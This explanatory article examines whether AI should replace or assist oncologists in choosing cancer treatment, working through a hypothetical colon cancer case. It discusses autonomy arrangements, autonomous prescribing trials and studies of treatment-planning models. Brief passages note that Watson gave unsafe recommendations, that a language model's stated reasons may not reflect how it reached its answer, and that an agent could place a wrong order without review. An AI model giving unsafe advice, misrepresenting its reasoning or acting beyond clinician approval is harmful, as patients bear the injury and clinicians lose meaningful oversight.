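# Replacing or assisting clinicians: human oversight of AI in cancer treatment

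## How is a cancer treatment chosen, and where does AI come in?

Human oversight of AI in cancer treatment is a person's power and duty to check, change or stop what an AI system recommends for a patient. That person is usually an oncologist, a cancer specialist. AI systems can now read a patient's records and propose a treatment, which raises the question of how much weight the proposal should carry. A clinician (a licensed health professional who treats patients) could consider it, then make the decision and be responsible for it. Or the proposal could take effect without a clinician judging the case.

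So far, hospitals mostly use AI for narrower tasks. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed over 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, but most approved tools in cancer care do one specific task with one type of data. As of October 2026, no AI tool had approval to determine a lung cancer patient's treatment, according to *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a report from that year's world congress on lung cancer.

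A hypothetical patient, a 71-year-old violin maker, has just had surgery to remove a cancer from his colon. The cancer had reached two lymph nodes beside the bowel, but scans show none elsewhere in his body. He now has to decide with his doctors whether to have chemotherapy to lower the chance that the cancer comes back (adjuvant chemotherapy), and if so, which drugs to take.

### From the specimen to the prescription

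A pathologist examines the removed bowel under a microscope and records how deep the tumour had grown and how many lymph nodes contain cancer. These findings and the scans determine the stage. Stage III means the cancer has spread to tissue or lymph nodes near the bowel but not to distant organs. The violin maker's tumour had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall and spread to two nodes. *Early Stage Colon Cancer* (2026), the provincial guideline from Alberta Health Services in Canada, classifies such a tumour as stage IIIB and, when choosing chemotherapy, as a lower-risk stage III cancer.

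Laboratory tests can change the treatment options. Alberta Health Services wants every patient's tumour tested for mismatch repair deficiency, a fault in how cells correct copying errors in their DNA. The violin maker's tumour does not have this fault. If it did, the preferred treatment would include an immunotherapy drug, atezolizumab, as well as chemotherapy. A second test looks for variants of the DPYD gene that leave some people unable to break down the standard chemotherapy drugs safely, and he has none of them.

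AI is most established in diagnosis. Colliver and colleagues give as examples Paige Prostate Detect and Ibex, which analyse slides of prostate tissue, and GI Genius, which points out possible polyps to the doctor during a colonoscopy. Other models use slides, scans and laboratory values to predict how likely a cancer is to return, though Colliver and colleagues list this among the future uses of AI in oncology. AI also does clerical work. In *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026), a report on a conference panel, an executive of a US oncology network described AI that gathers details from PDFs, images and scattered files into a single chart, a job that human abstractors used to do.

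Once the stage and test results are known, the oncologist consults a guideline, which condenses trial results into advice for groups of patients. NICE, the English guideline body, advises doctors to offer people with stage III colon cancer three months of capecitabine tablets with oxaliplatin, which is given by drip. If that combination does not suit the patient, BMJ Best Practice's *NICE summary* lists as alternatives three to six months of oxaliplatin with two other drugs, or six months of a single drug such as capecitabine. The choice should depend on the pathology and the patient's general fitness, other illnesses, age and preferences. Alberta Health Services considers six months the best duration for oxaliplatin, but allows three for selected patients, who could include a fit man with a lower-risk tumour.

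Guidelines also keep growing. The May 2026 Alberta version advises a further genetic test for stage II and III tumours, and three years of daily aspirin for patients with certain alterations, based on a trial published only the previous September. An oncologist who treats many kinds of cancer has many such changes to follow, which makes a look-up tool useful. One doctor on the panel that Gallagher covered practises in a rural area and uses OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, for cancers she once rarely treated. The company says that nearly 65% of US physicians use it. The service retrieves passages from a library of medical sources and composes an answer from them, so it should not invent its references, but a badly framed question can still bring up the wrong ones.

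Some cases then go to a tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and others meet to recommend treatment for individual patients. Alberta Health Services asks for this review in complicated cases. The violin maker's case is arguably not medically complicated, so some hospitals might never send it to a board. Before a board meets, AI can condense hundreds of pages of notes. It can also help match patients to clinical trials and suggest a regimen, meaning a set of drugs with doses and a timetable. Mihaela Aldea, an oncologist at the Gustave Roussy cancer centre in France, told the lung cancer congress that AI had already become useful for reviewing and proposing management options in routine practice, ASCO AI in Oncology reported. No approved tool determines treatment, and her remark doesn't contradict this, because a doctor must still adopt any proposal.

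For cancers that doctors treat with radiation, AI also outlines the tumour and nearby healthy organs on the planning scan, so that the beam can hit the tumour and spare the organs. The Alberta guideline does not list radiotherapy as an option for the violin maker.

In the consultation that follows, NICE wants the patient and clinicians to choose the drug jointly, after discussing side effects, how the patient would take the drug, his condition and his preferences. He consents by agreeing to a treatment after that discussion, and he may decline chemotherapy entirely. "Ambient" AI software listens to the conversation and drafts the clinical note. Patients also use AI themselves. A doctor on the panel recalled a patient who refused an iron preparation because a chatbot had warned of a complication that the doctor had never seen. When Colliver and colleagues surveyed 475 people in the UK, most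 of them current or former cancer patients, 36% were unsure about AI assistance in their treatment or unwilling to accept it.

Once the patient has agreed, the oncologist enters and signs an order giving the drug, dose and dates, and the pharmacy acts on it. This is the step clinicians seem least willing to hand over. The rural oncologist in Gallagher's report would never let an AI agent place orders for her, because she holds herself responsible for anything that carries her name.

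The order can also change during treatment. Before each new cycle of chemotherapy, the oncologist checks blood counts and side effects, and may lower a dose, postpone it or drop one of the drugs. *Adjuvant chemotherapy in elderly colon cancer patients* (Eslinger and Sonbol, 2026) reports that in a Dutch group of patients aged 70 or over, only 33% of those on an oxaliplatin combination completed every planned cycle, compared with 55% of those on capecitabine alone. For a patient of the violin maker's age, then, much of the treatment he receives depends on decisions made after the first one. People who want to give AI some independence are drawn to these repeated, rule-like adjustments. An OpenEvidence executive on the panel proposed starting with daily patient check-ins and dose changes under a fixed protocol. The oncology network's executive objected that the clinician is still liable if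 an agent fails to pass on a serious symptom.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

People use "AI" for all of these tools, but they work differently and go wrong differently.

A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a fixed kind of output. Its developers train it on past patients whose outcomes they know. For the violin maker, the inputs might be his age, the stage of his cancer and an image of the tumour slide, and the output might be the probability that the cancer returns within five years.

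That number is not enough to decide whether he should have oxaliplatin, because it forecasts how he will fare, not how much the treatment will help him. In colon cancer, for example, patients whose tumours have a high level of microsatellite instability, the trace that faulty mismatch repair leaves in the DNA, do better than other patients. In a study that Alberta Health Services cites, they died at about a third of the rate of other patients over five years, yet fluorouracil chemotherapy did not improve their survival. The marker helps predict both the outlook and the drug's benefit, but the two predictions rest on different comparisons. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "treatment-effect models" for systems that try to predict how much difference one treatment would make over another for a particular patient. Aldea told the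 lung cancer congress that validating such a prediction ideally takes a randomised trial in which some patients get the treatment and others do not. Records of past patients who all received the same drugs do not provide that comparison.

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Its input doesn't need a fixed format, so a doctor can paste in the pathology report and a letter from the family doctor, ask what to do, and get a regimen with a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may not describe how the model arrived at its answer, even if they are fluent.

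Colliver and colleagues propose a design for breast cancer that is easier to inspect, though they present it only as a concept. The system first estimates the facts an oncologist would use, such as the tumour's stage and grade (how abnormal its cells look), and then computes a recommendation from those facts alone. If it estimates grade 1 but the pathologist has found grade 2, the oncologist corrects the entry and the recommendation updates.

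An agent is a system that uses a model, often a language model, and outside tools to carry out a task in several steps. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, describe a loop in which the system plans, calls a tool or a database, reads the result and revises the plan. In the violin maker's case, an agent could fetch the pathology report, find that the DPYD result is missing, request it, look up the guideline, calculate the dose and draft the order. The agent could also place the order if the hospital's software permits it.

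The same language model can power a chatbot or an agent, and the main difference here is what it is permitted to do. A chatbot's error harms nobody until a person acts on it, but an agent can send a wrong order to the pharmacy by itself. Smaller errors also matter more in an agent. If the system cannot find a biomarker result, it should flag the gap, as a speaker on the panel put it, rather than treat the result as negative. In colon cancer, that mistake could deprive a patient of the chance of immunotherapy. There is little evidence from real care. Most of the 557 studies of medical agents that Fan and colleagues mapped relied on public benchmarks, simulations, old records or small panels of experts.

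### The violin maker's options

He has three: no chemotherapy, six months of capecitabine alone, or three months of capecitabine with oxaliplatin. The hospital's AI system recommends the combination.

The case for some chemotherapy is fairly strong. Alberta Health Services estimates that fluorouracil-based treatment reduces the relative risk of death by 30% to 36% in stage III disease. The figures for older patients come largely from registries. Among Americans aged 70 or over with stage III disease, 61.3% of those who had chemotherapy had not died of their cancer after five years, compared with 50.7% of those who had none. Eslinger and Sonbol cite these numbers but warn that doctors tend to give chemotherapy to fitter patients, who might have lived longer anyway.

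Oxaliplatin is the contested part of the treatment. In MOSAIC, the trial that established its use, 66.4% of stage III patients who received it were alive and disease-free after five years, compared with 58.9% of those who did not. Most patients in the trial were much younger than the violin maker. For those aged 70 and over, Eslinger and Sonbol report a hazard ratio of 0.93, meaning that relapse or death occurred at 93% of the rate seen without the drug. The 95% confidence interval was 0.64 to 1.35, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a third. Two other large trials were just as inconclusive for this age group.

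Other evidence tends to support the AI. A pooled analysis of four trials found a benefit in older patients, though a smaller one than in younger patients. MDedge's *Multi-agent vs. single-agent adjuvant chemotherapy in elderly patients* (2022) summarised a study of 20,257 patients in which combination treatment was associated with a 19% lower death rate at ages 70 to 75, but with no clear benefit above 75. At 71, he is in the first group. But the study looked back at treatments doctors had already chosen, so the patients given the combination may again have been fitter to begin with.

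The harm from oxaliplatin is better established. The drug injures the nerves of the hands and feet, and the damage builds up with the dose. Iveson, Boyd and colleagues call it "chronic and often irreversible" in *3-month versus 6-month adjuvant chemotherapy*. Between 8% and 24% of patients have lasting nerve damage, depending on how long they took the drug, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ctDNA-Guided Colon Cancer Chemo Trial Missed Its Relapse-Free Target*. A three-month course should put the violin maker's risk towards the lower end. The trial in that article tested whether a blood test for leftover tumour DNA could show who may safely skip oxaliplatin. It missed its target: 12 of the 100 patients who tested negative relapsed within two years.

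Experts who know all this still disagree. NICE recommends offering the combination first, with age as one factor to weigh. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes the main US guideline, notes that a survival benefit from oxaliplatin has not been firmly established at 70 or over, and accepts capecitabine alone. Eslinger and Sonbol would give most older patients the single drug. A French randomised trial, ADAGE, has compared the two options in patients aged 70 and over. *Tolerance of adjuvant chemotherapy in older patients*, an early report on 757 of these patients, gave 2026 as the date for results on effectiveness. Eslinger and Sonbol were still waiting for those results in April of that year.

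The AI's recommendation is not a mistake, since a competent oncologist could make the same one. Another could read the same trials and recommend capecitabine alone. The violin maker may care about the difference more than either oncologist, because he works by touch. Should the AI system decide, or should a clinician decide with him? And who should be responsible if he loses the feeling in his fingers, or if he goes without oxaliplatin and the cancer comes back?

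## What is the difference between replacing a clinician and assisting one?

People who ask whether AI will replace oncologists may be asking about a task, a decision, or responsibility for the decision. An AI system takes over a task when it does work that a clinician used to do, such as finding the violin maker's DPYD result and calculating his dose. It takes over the decision when its choice of treatment takes effect without a clinician judging his case herself. Responsibility shifts when a hospital, a company or perhaps nobody has to answer for the choice instead of the clinician.

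Tasks, decisions and liability (the legal duty to compensate) can each shift away from the oncologist without the others. Software that gathers scattered records into one chart takes over a task, but the oncologist still chooses the drugs and is responsible for that choice. If a hospital required its oncologists to follow an AI system's choice of regimen, they would lose the decision but still examine patients, enter orders and check blood counts, and they might still be liable for the results. If a developer promised to compensate every patient harmed by its recommendations, it would take on some of the liability, but oncologists who remained free to refuse those recommendations would still make the decision.

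The dispute over AI in cancer treatment is mostly about who chooses the treatment. An oncologist who lets AI do her paperwork has given up some tasks, but AI has not replaced her as long as she still makes that choice and is accountable for it.

Chen and Gale (2026), in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*, draw the line differently, using a distinction from economics. In their example, skilled doctors perform at 70 out of 100 and less skilled doctors at 50. An AI tool that lifts the two groups to 80 and 70 is "physician-substituting", because it narrows the gap by making up for skill that the weaker doctors lack. A tool that lifts them to 90 and 60 widens the gap and is "physician-complementing". The doctors could still be making every decision in this example, so a "substituting" tool may only be advising them. *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence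 in Oncology*, which Chen and Gale published three months earlier, used the same word for AI that replaces some or all human faculties, which is closer to the ordinary meaning.

### How much the system may do by itself

A hospital can give an AI system more or less freedom to act. Here is the violin maker's case under six arrangements, from least freedom to most.

| Arrangement | What happens in the violin maker's case | If the oncologist does nothing |
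|---|---|---|
| Information only | The system shows her the trial results for patients over 70 and his test results. It proposes no treatment. | He gets no chemotherapy. |
| Recommendation | The system proposes three months of capecitabine with oxaliplatin and gives reasons. She writes any order herself. | He gets no chemotherapy. |
| Order that waits for approval | The system drafts the complete order. The pharmacy receives it once she signs. | He gets no chemotherapy. |
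| Order that takes effect unless she vetoes it | The system sends the order and notifies her. The pharmacy prepares the drugs on Thursday unless she stops it. | He gets oxaliplatin. |
| Action with later audit | The pharmacy acts on the system's order. Reviewers look at a sample of cases every few months. | He gets oxaliplatin, and a reviewer may or may not see his case. |
| Action with no review | The pharmacy acts on the system's order, and no clinician checks it before or afterwards. | He gets oxaliplatin. |

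The biggest step is from requiring the oncologist's approval to giving her a veto. She can stop the oxaliplatin under both rules, but they have different results if she doesn't respond, perhaps because she is ill that week or misses the notification among two hundred others. Under the approval rule, the violin maker's treatment starts late, whereas under the veto rule he receives a drug that no clinician has considered for him. A veto rule can therefore amount to either assistance or replacement, depending on whether she reviews the decision.

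Requiring approval is not always safer, because doing nothing can also be dangerous. The safer rule depends on how urgent the treatment is and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Nerve damage from oxaliplatin is often permanent, so an audit after three months might protect the next patient but would come too late for the violin maker. Postponing a cycle by a few days because of a low blood count is much easier to correct. A hospital could sensibly require approval for the first prescription and let the system postpone cycles subject to a veto. The same patient's treatment would then come under two arrangements.

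The violin maker has to consent under all six. Without clinical review, he could still refuse the infusion, but he would be the only check, and he might not know that another competent oncologist would have offered him capecitabine alone.

### The oncologist who signs everything

Suppose the hospital requires an oncologist's approval, and at the end of a long clinic she signs thirty drafted orders in five minutes. She would have signed the violin maker's order even if the system had drafted capecitabine alone. Because she would have signed whatever the system chose, it has replaced her in making these decisions, even if the hospital calls it assistance.

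A record of an oncologist signing every recommendation can't prove that the AI system has replaced them. An oncologist who studied every case closely and agreed each time would leave the same record. The difference between replacing and assisting is whether anything about a case could have led the oncologist to refuse.

Clinicians already rely on a great deal that they don't check, so a clinician's "own judgement" cannot mean working everything out from scratch. No oncologist reruns the DPYD test or rereads the MOSAIC trial before each prescription, and nobody thinks the laboratory has replaced her. But the laboratory supplies one fact, and a guideline gives advice about a group of patients. Somebody still has to decide whether that advice suits a 71-year-old man who works with his fingertips. An AI recommendation for this particular patient covers that decision as well, and if the oncologist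 relies on it there too, she has nothing left to judge. At a minimum, she should know the facts that the choice depends on and be able to tell him why the combination suits him better than the single drug.

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue that "decision support" is the wrong name for most clinical AI tools, because they give doctors "ready-made conclusions" that compete with the doctors' own judgement. They would prefer tools that help doctors reason under uncertainty and notice their own biases. Their main example is sepsis in children, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a drafted chemotherapy order awaiting a signature is also a ready-made conclusion. Tired doctors can be expected to sign it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence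 shows it is wrong.

An AI can take over a decision while the clinician remains responsible for it. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn that the clinician could then be liable for harm from AI actions that she had no real means of verifying.

Labels can also overstate a system's independence. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, install or use medical AI. They found that systems sold as "agentic", which suggests independent action, work under near-total human oversight, and that the interviewees disagreed about what the word meant. Twenty interviews cannot show how common the mislabelling is, but it still matters because some legal scholars want liability to depend on how autonomous a system is. A court would then have to establish who actually made the clinical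 judgement, and could not rely on the sales material or the signature for that.

### An algorithm that prescribed, subject to a veto

The daGOAT trial (NCT05600855) is a real case near the middle of the scale. LaRocco and colleagues know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing.

The patients had received blood-forming stem cells from a donor whose tissue type only half matched their own. Doctors use such transplants mainly to treat blood cancers. The donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body, a complication called graft-versus-host disease, and the severe acute form can be fatal. Ruxolitinib, a drug that dampens the immune response, may prevent it. But the drug can be risky for people with low blood counts, so doctors would like to give it only to patients who are likely to need it. The daGOAT model ("dynamic aGVHD Onset Anticipation Tianjin") estimates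 who those patients are. It tracked more than 140 changing clinical variables for each patient, according to Chen and Gale, who both worked on the trial.

The Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital, in *A prospective, single-arm clinical trial of prevention of severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, set out to test whether ruxolitinib was safe and effective for adults whom the model placed at high risk. This phase 2 trial at one hospital in Tianjin, China, was single-arm, meaning that it had no randomised comparison group. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists enrolment as 115. The main outcome was severe acute graft-versus-host disease within 100 days, according to MedPath's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, another copy of the registration.

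Physicians could modify or decline each prescription, but Chen and Gale report that most physicians and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe. They don't say how many prescriptions physicians vetoed, or how many patients developed severe disease. A low veto count could mean either that the prescriptions were good or that the physicians had stopped checking them. Without a randomised comparison, even excellent outcomes could not show that the algorithm prescribed better than the physicians would have.

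A larger, randomised phase 3 trial should give better evidence about the treatment. It has a target of 438 patients and had not begun recruiting in May 2026 (Syfrah, 2026). The model will sort patients in the experimental group into three levels of risk between days 17 and 23 after the transplant. High-risk patients will take ruxolitinib twice a day, intermediate-risk patients once a day and low-risk patients not at all. The control group will receive standard prevention without ruxolitinib. The trial can test whether ruxolitinib prevents severe disease when given according to the model's predictions, but not whether the model chooses patients better than physicians do, because no group will receive the drug on a physician's judgement.

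The developers of the AI in the first trial use the word "autonomous" in the title of their published results, but the same research group defined "AI prescription" more cautiously in a survey of Chinese doctors. In *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2025) told respondents that the system executes a prescription automatically if the physician thinks it safe, reasonable and economical. That sounds more like requiring the physician's approval than allowing a veto. The researchers had also chosen the drug before any patient enrolled in the trial, so the algorithm only predicted risk, and people had written the rule that linked its prediction to treatment.

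The physician's part is hard to classify too. Nobody can recalculate a risk from 140 variables in their head. Chen and Gale mention an earlier study of transplants for breast cancer, in which specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient before giving an opinion, but their recommendations turned out to depend on three or four. A physician who reviewed a daGOAT prescription could probably tell whether something made ruxolitinib unsafe for that patient, but could not easily tell whether the risk estimate was right. So the algorithm in effect decided who needed the drug, and the physician's oversight, though real, was limited to deciding whether there was a reason to withhold it.

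The trial is also a weak precedent for the violin maker's choice. daGOAT predicts one event over a few months, and everybody involved wants to avoid that event. The violin maker has to weigh a possible relapse years from now against the feeling in his fingers, and he can't determine how much each should count from a prediction, even an accurate one.

### AI as a junior colleague

In their 2026 article *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*, Chen and Gale suggest that oncologists think of AI as someone they delegate to. Their "AI Doc" would propose the most rational prescription it could, and the oncologist in charge would accept, modify or reject it. The system would enter the order once she had confirmed the decision, so on the scale above this is an order that waits for approval.

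They want oncologists to begin by deciding which tasks to keep. One is telling patients about treatment decisions, since most patients would rather talk to their oncologist than to a bot. They think the AI may do other tasks better than people, such as following a protocol with many branches or searching a patient's records for drugs likely to cause an adverse event. The division of labour would vary by disease. In childhood acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, carrying out the protocol is harder than choosing it, so they expect the AI Doc to help mostly with orders for drugs and tests. The violin maker's regimen, by contrast, is fairly simple to carry out but hard to choose.

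They observe that few senior oncologists would object to giving such work to a capable and well-read junior physician. The worry about AI is how to monitor it and correct its mistakes. The comparison is right in one important respect, since a senior doctor can hand over the work on a prescription and still be in charge of it. But juniors are easy to supervise largely because they are people.

A senior doctor can ask a junior why he chose oxaliplatin, and the junior can admit that he never asked what the patient did for a living. A language model can also give reasons, but they may not be its real ones. Once corrected, the junior will probably remember the violin maker when a pianist comes in. The AI may not change at all, or it may change in every hospital at once when the developer releases an update. Chen and Gale expect the AI Doc to adapt to an oncologist's style of communication, but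 a system could do that without improving its judgement. A popular model could also repeat one mistake across hundreds of hospitals, whereas a junior's blind spot affects the patients he sees.

I think the analogy is weakest on responsibility.

A junior doctor holds a licence, owes patients his own duty of care and can lose his career over a reckless prescription, so a senior doctor who delegates to him shares responsibility with him. Chen and Gale give the AI Doc the "responsibility" of diligently proposing the best prescription, but software has no licence to lose and cannot compensate anyone. The junior's share of responsibility therefore has to go to the oncologist, the hospital or the developer. Delegation doesn't solve the problem of the thirty signatures either, since a busy senior doctor can sign a junior's orders without reading them.

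### The American Medical Association, Utah and Congress

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", meaning technology that adds to human intelligence rather than substituting for it. In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework on the physician's role. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA accepts in the framework that technology will change individual tasks, but holds that physicians have lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop", though he doubted that merely performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine.

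The AMA is thus willing to hand tasks to AI, but not the decision or the responsibility. However, "augmented" describes an aim, and an oncologist who signs thirty orders without reading them still counts as being in the loop. She would not if hospitals took the emphasis on clinical judgement seriously. The AMA also represents the profession whose role is in question, and other doctors disagree with it. Owens describes an opinion piece published that same week in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argued that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

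Some US lawmakers are already considering the far end of the scale, and Utah is testing it in a pilot programme with a company called Doctronic, in which an AI agent processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions. LaRocco and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the programme covers 192 drugs and allows the AI to prescribe without clinician oversight. A renewal continues an existing treatment, so the programme could not start the violin maker on chemotherapy. It could matter to people who take hormone tablets for years after breast cancer, if any of those drugs are among the 192.

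The federal bill H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further by allowing an officially authorised AI system to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. LaRocco and colleagues still described it as a proposal in June 2026. The wording they quote refers to drugs in general, so the bill could in principle apply to cancer drugs. The Food and Drug Administration had not cleared any autonomous AI prescribing service when they wrote, so no product was ready to use the bill's provisions.

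Clinicians seem to want AI to have much less prescribing authority than the bill would permit. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers recruited through email lists, who may not be typical. Of these, 23.5% supported AI renewing low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off when patients had no complex conditions. Support was 5% or lower for new prescriptions, such as a first course of oxaliplatin.

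## How good are AI systems at choosing cancer treatment?

Recent AI systems often recommend the same cancer treatment as specialists. In one blind test, oncologists rated an AI system's plans about as correct and safe as their colleagues' plans. But nearly all the evidence comes from old or invented cases. It can show what a system would have recommended and whether experts approved, but not whether patients would have lived longer or had fewer side effects.

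### Watson for Oncology

The best-known early system was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. IBM promised hospitals elsewhere access to that centre's expertise. A doctor entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into groups, including "recommended" and "for consideration".

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes two early studies of colorectal cancer, one with 99 patients and one with about 250. Watson's options matched the doctors' choices in a high proportion of cases, especially in standard stage II and III disease. However, the studies counted a match if the doctors' choice appeared in either of Watson's two groups, "recommended" or "for consideration". If Watson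 had recommended the combination for the violin maker and listed capecitabine alone for consideration, either prescription would have counted as a match.

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson, and that its training had relied on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. A system can evidently agree with doctors most of the time and still sometimes give dangerous advice. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

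### Plans that oncologists rated

*An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes GatorOnco, a University of Florida prototype that writes treatment plans for colorectal cancer. The researchers further trained a small open language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on medical text, including years of notes from their own hospital, and then on cases that the hospital's oncologists had annotated. While drafting a plan, GatorOnco can search the US guidelines and use what it finds.

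In the last stage of training, the model earned a score for each plan. It got nothing if it chose the wrong type of treatment, such as surgery when the oncologists had chosen chemotherapy. If the type was right, the score depended on the drugs:

score = 1 + 0.5 × (2 × number of drugs in both plans) ÷ (drugs in the AI's plan + drugs in the oncologists' plan)

Suppose the oncologists gave the violin maker capecitabine with oxaliplatin, and the model proposed capecitabine alone. The two plans share one drug, so the score is 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 1.33 out of a possible 1.5. Oxaliplatin could leave him without feeling in his fingers, but the choice of whether to include it changes the score by only about 0.17.

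Lyu and colleagues tested GatorOnco on 79 patients whose cases they had kept out of its training. For each patient they collected three plans: GatorOnco's, one from the original Llama model, and the one in the patient's notes, which oncologists had completed or corrected where necessary. Five oncologists from the same hospital rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which. GatorOnco's plans and those from the notes scored almost the same for correctness (4.09 and 4.11) and the same for safety (both 4.22).

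This is good evidence that a specialised system can write plans that specialists accept. The cases were real, and the raters judged both human and AI plans without knowing the source. But two of the five raters had helped to annotate the cases, so they might have recognised some of the plans. A rare but serious error can also have little effect on an average rating. Even if none of the 79 plans had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous plans could plausibly be as high as 4%. Lyu and colleagues don't consider GatorOnco ready for patient care, and they want a later version to defer to a doctor when its confidence is low.

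OncoBrain received higher ratings, but in a weaker test. It combines general language models with a search of cancer guidelines and an automatic check for unsafe advice. *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (Spiess, Zitu and colleagues, 2026) reports 173 reviews of OncoBrain's plans by specialist oncologists, other physicians and advanced practice providers. The three groups' average ratings for agreement with evidence and guidelines ranged from 4.56 to 4.70 out of 5.

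GPT models drafted the cases and clinicians then edited them, so the cases were probably tidier than real medical records. The reviewers knew that the plans came from an AI system and had no doctors' plans to compare them with. The specialists gave OncoBrain the top score for saving time in all 50 of their reviews, but this was their impression, and the paper reports no measured times. Four of the paper's authors list Oncobrain, Inc. as an affiliation, although the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

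### Do raters reward clear writing?

GatorOnco scored slightly higher overall than the oncologists, by about 0.14 points. Nearly all of that lead came from readability (4.46 against 4.19) and completeness (3.91 against 3.52). Doctors often write notes in a hurry, for colleagues who can fill in the gaps, whereas a language model can spell everything out with little extra time. A longer, clearer plan doesn't improve the treatment itself, though it may save the next reader some work.

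The original Llama model's plans were about as readable as the oncologists' and scored higher for completeness (3.77), but they scored only 2.72 for safety. This is reassuring about the raters, since they could tell when a well-written plan recommended bad treatment.

*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that oncologists can judge how clearly a recommendation is written separately from its substance. Four oncologists rated recommendations from four language models for 151 patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. They rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking as clearer than the older ChatGPT-4o, but their ratings of how readily they could apply the two models' recommendations in practice did not differ significantly.

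However, Llama's plans may have been bad enough for anyone to notice, and good writing could still hide subtler mistakes. Researchers could test this by rewriting the doctors' plans in the AI's style, without changing any treatment, to see whether the plans' ratings for correctness and safety rise.

### What agreement with a tumour board can prove

Most other studies take cases that a tumour board has already discussed, give the same information to a language model and count how often the model agrees with the board. The percentage means little unless we know how often the board made its most common choice.

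*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' choices with those of a multidisciplinary board in 107 cases from a South Korean hospital. The patients had cancers of the bile ducts, gallbladder or pancreas, or of the point where the ducts enter the bowel. Each model had to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, active surveillance or further tests. On their first answers, GPT-4o agreed with the board in 72.9% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 68.2%, Gemini 3 Pro in 67.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.6%.

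The board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so always answering "chemotherapy" would have matched its decisions in 72.0% of cases. Only GPT-4o did better on its first answers, by one patient. The comparison is fair because Jo and colleagues sorted the board's decisions and the models' answers into the same five categories, under the same rules. If a plan combined several treatments, they counted whichever came first.

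The models were still more useful than that rule, which would have missed all 25 patients whom the board sent for surgery. The models identified some of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa takes account of this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For the rule, the observed agreement with the board and the agreement expected by chance are both 72%, so kappa is zero. GPT-4o spread its answers over several options. Given how often it and the board chose each one, they would have agreed by chance in about 52% of cases. Their actual agreement gives a kappa of 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4o was therefore responding to differences between patients, even though its raw agreement with the board was almost the same as the rule's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's kappa was only 0.12.

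Other studies look better under the same check. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 German cases. Half were bile duct cancers and half were hepatocellular carcinomas, which start in the liver's own cells. Farzaliyeva and colleagues tested two Google models on 300 colorectal cases in Turkey. They gave Gemini 2.5 the text of a treatment guideline with each case, while MedGemma, a smaller model with medical training, relied on what it had already learned.

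| Cases | Board's most common decision | Agreement if a rule always gave that answer | Agreement of the AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct and pancreas (Jo and colleagues) | Chemotherapy | 72% | 49% to 73% on first answers |
| Bile duct (Palzer and colleagues) | Surgery | 56% | GPT-5.4: 80%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 56% |
| Hepatocellular carcinoma (Palzer and colleagues) | Surgery and systemic (whole-body) drug treatment, equally often | 20% | GPT-5.4: 66%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 38% |
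| Colorectal (Farzaliyeva and colleagues) | Chemotherapy before or after surgery | 42% | Gemini 2.5: 85%; MedGemma: 70% to 74% |

Gemini's 85% is impressive against a baseline of 42%. It is also the closest result to the violin maker's case, because most of these patients were having their post-surgery treatment reviewed. But his two chemotherapy options fall into the same category, so a model could recommend either and still match a board that had chosen the other. Two senior board members therefore also reviewed the detailed recommendations, including the drugs. They judged that 81.7% of Gemini's recommendations fully agreed with the board's and that 2.3% were harmful. They judged 12% to 15% of MedGemma's to be harmful, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers.

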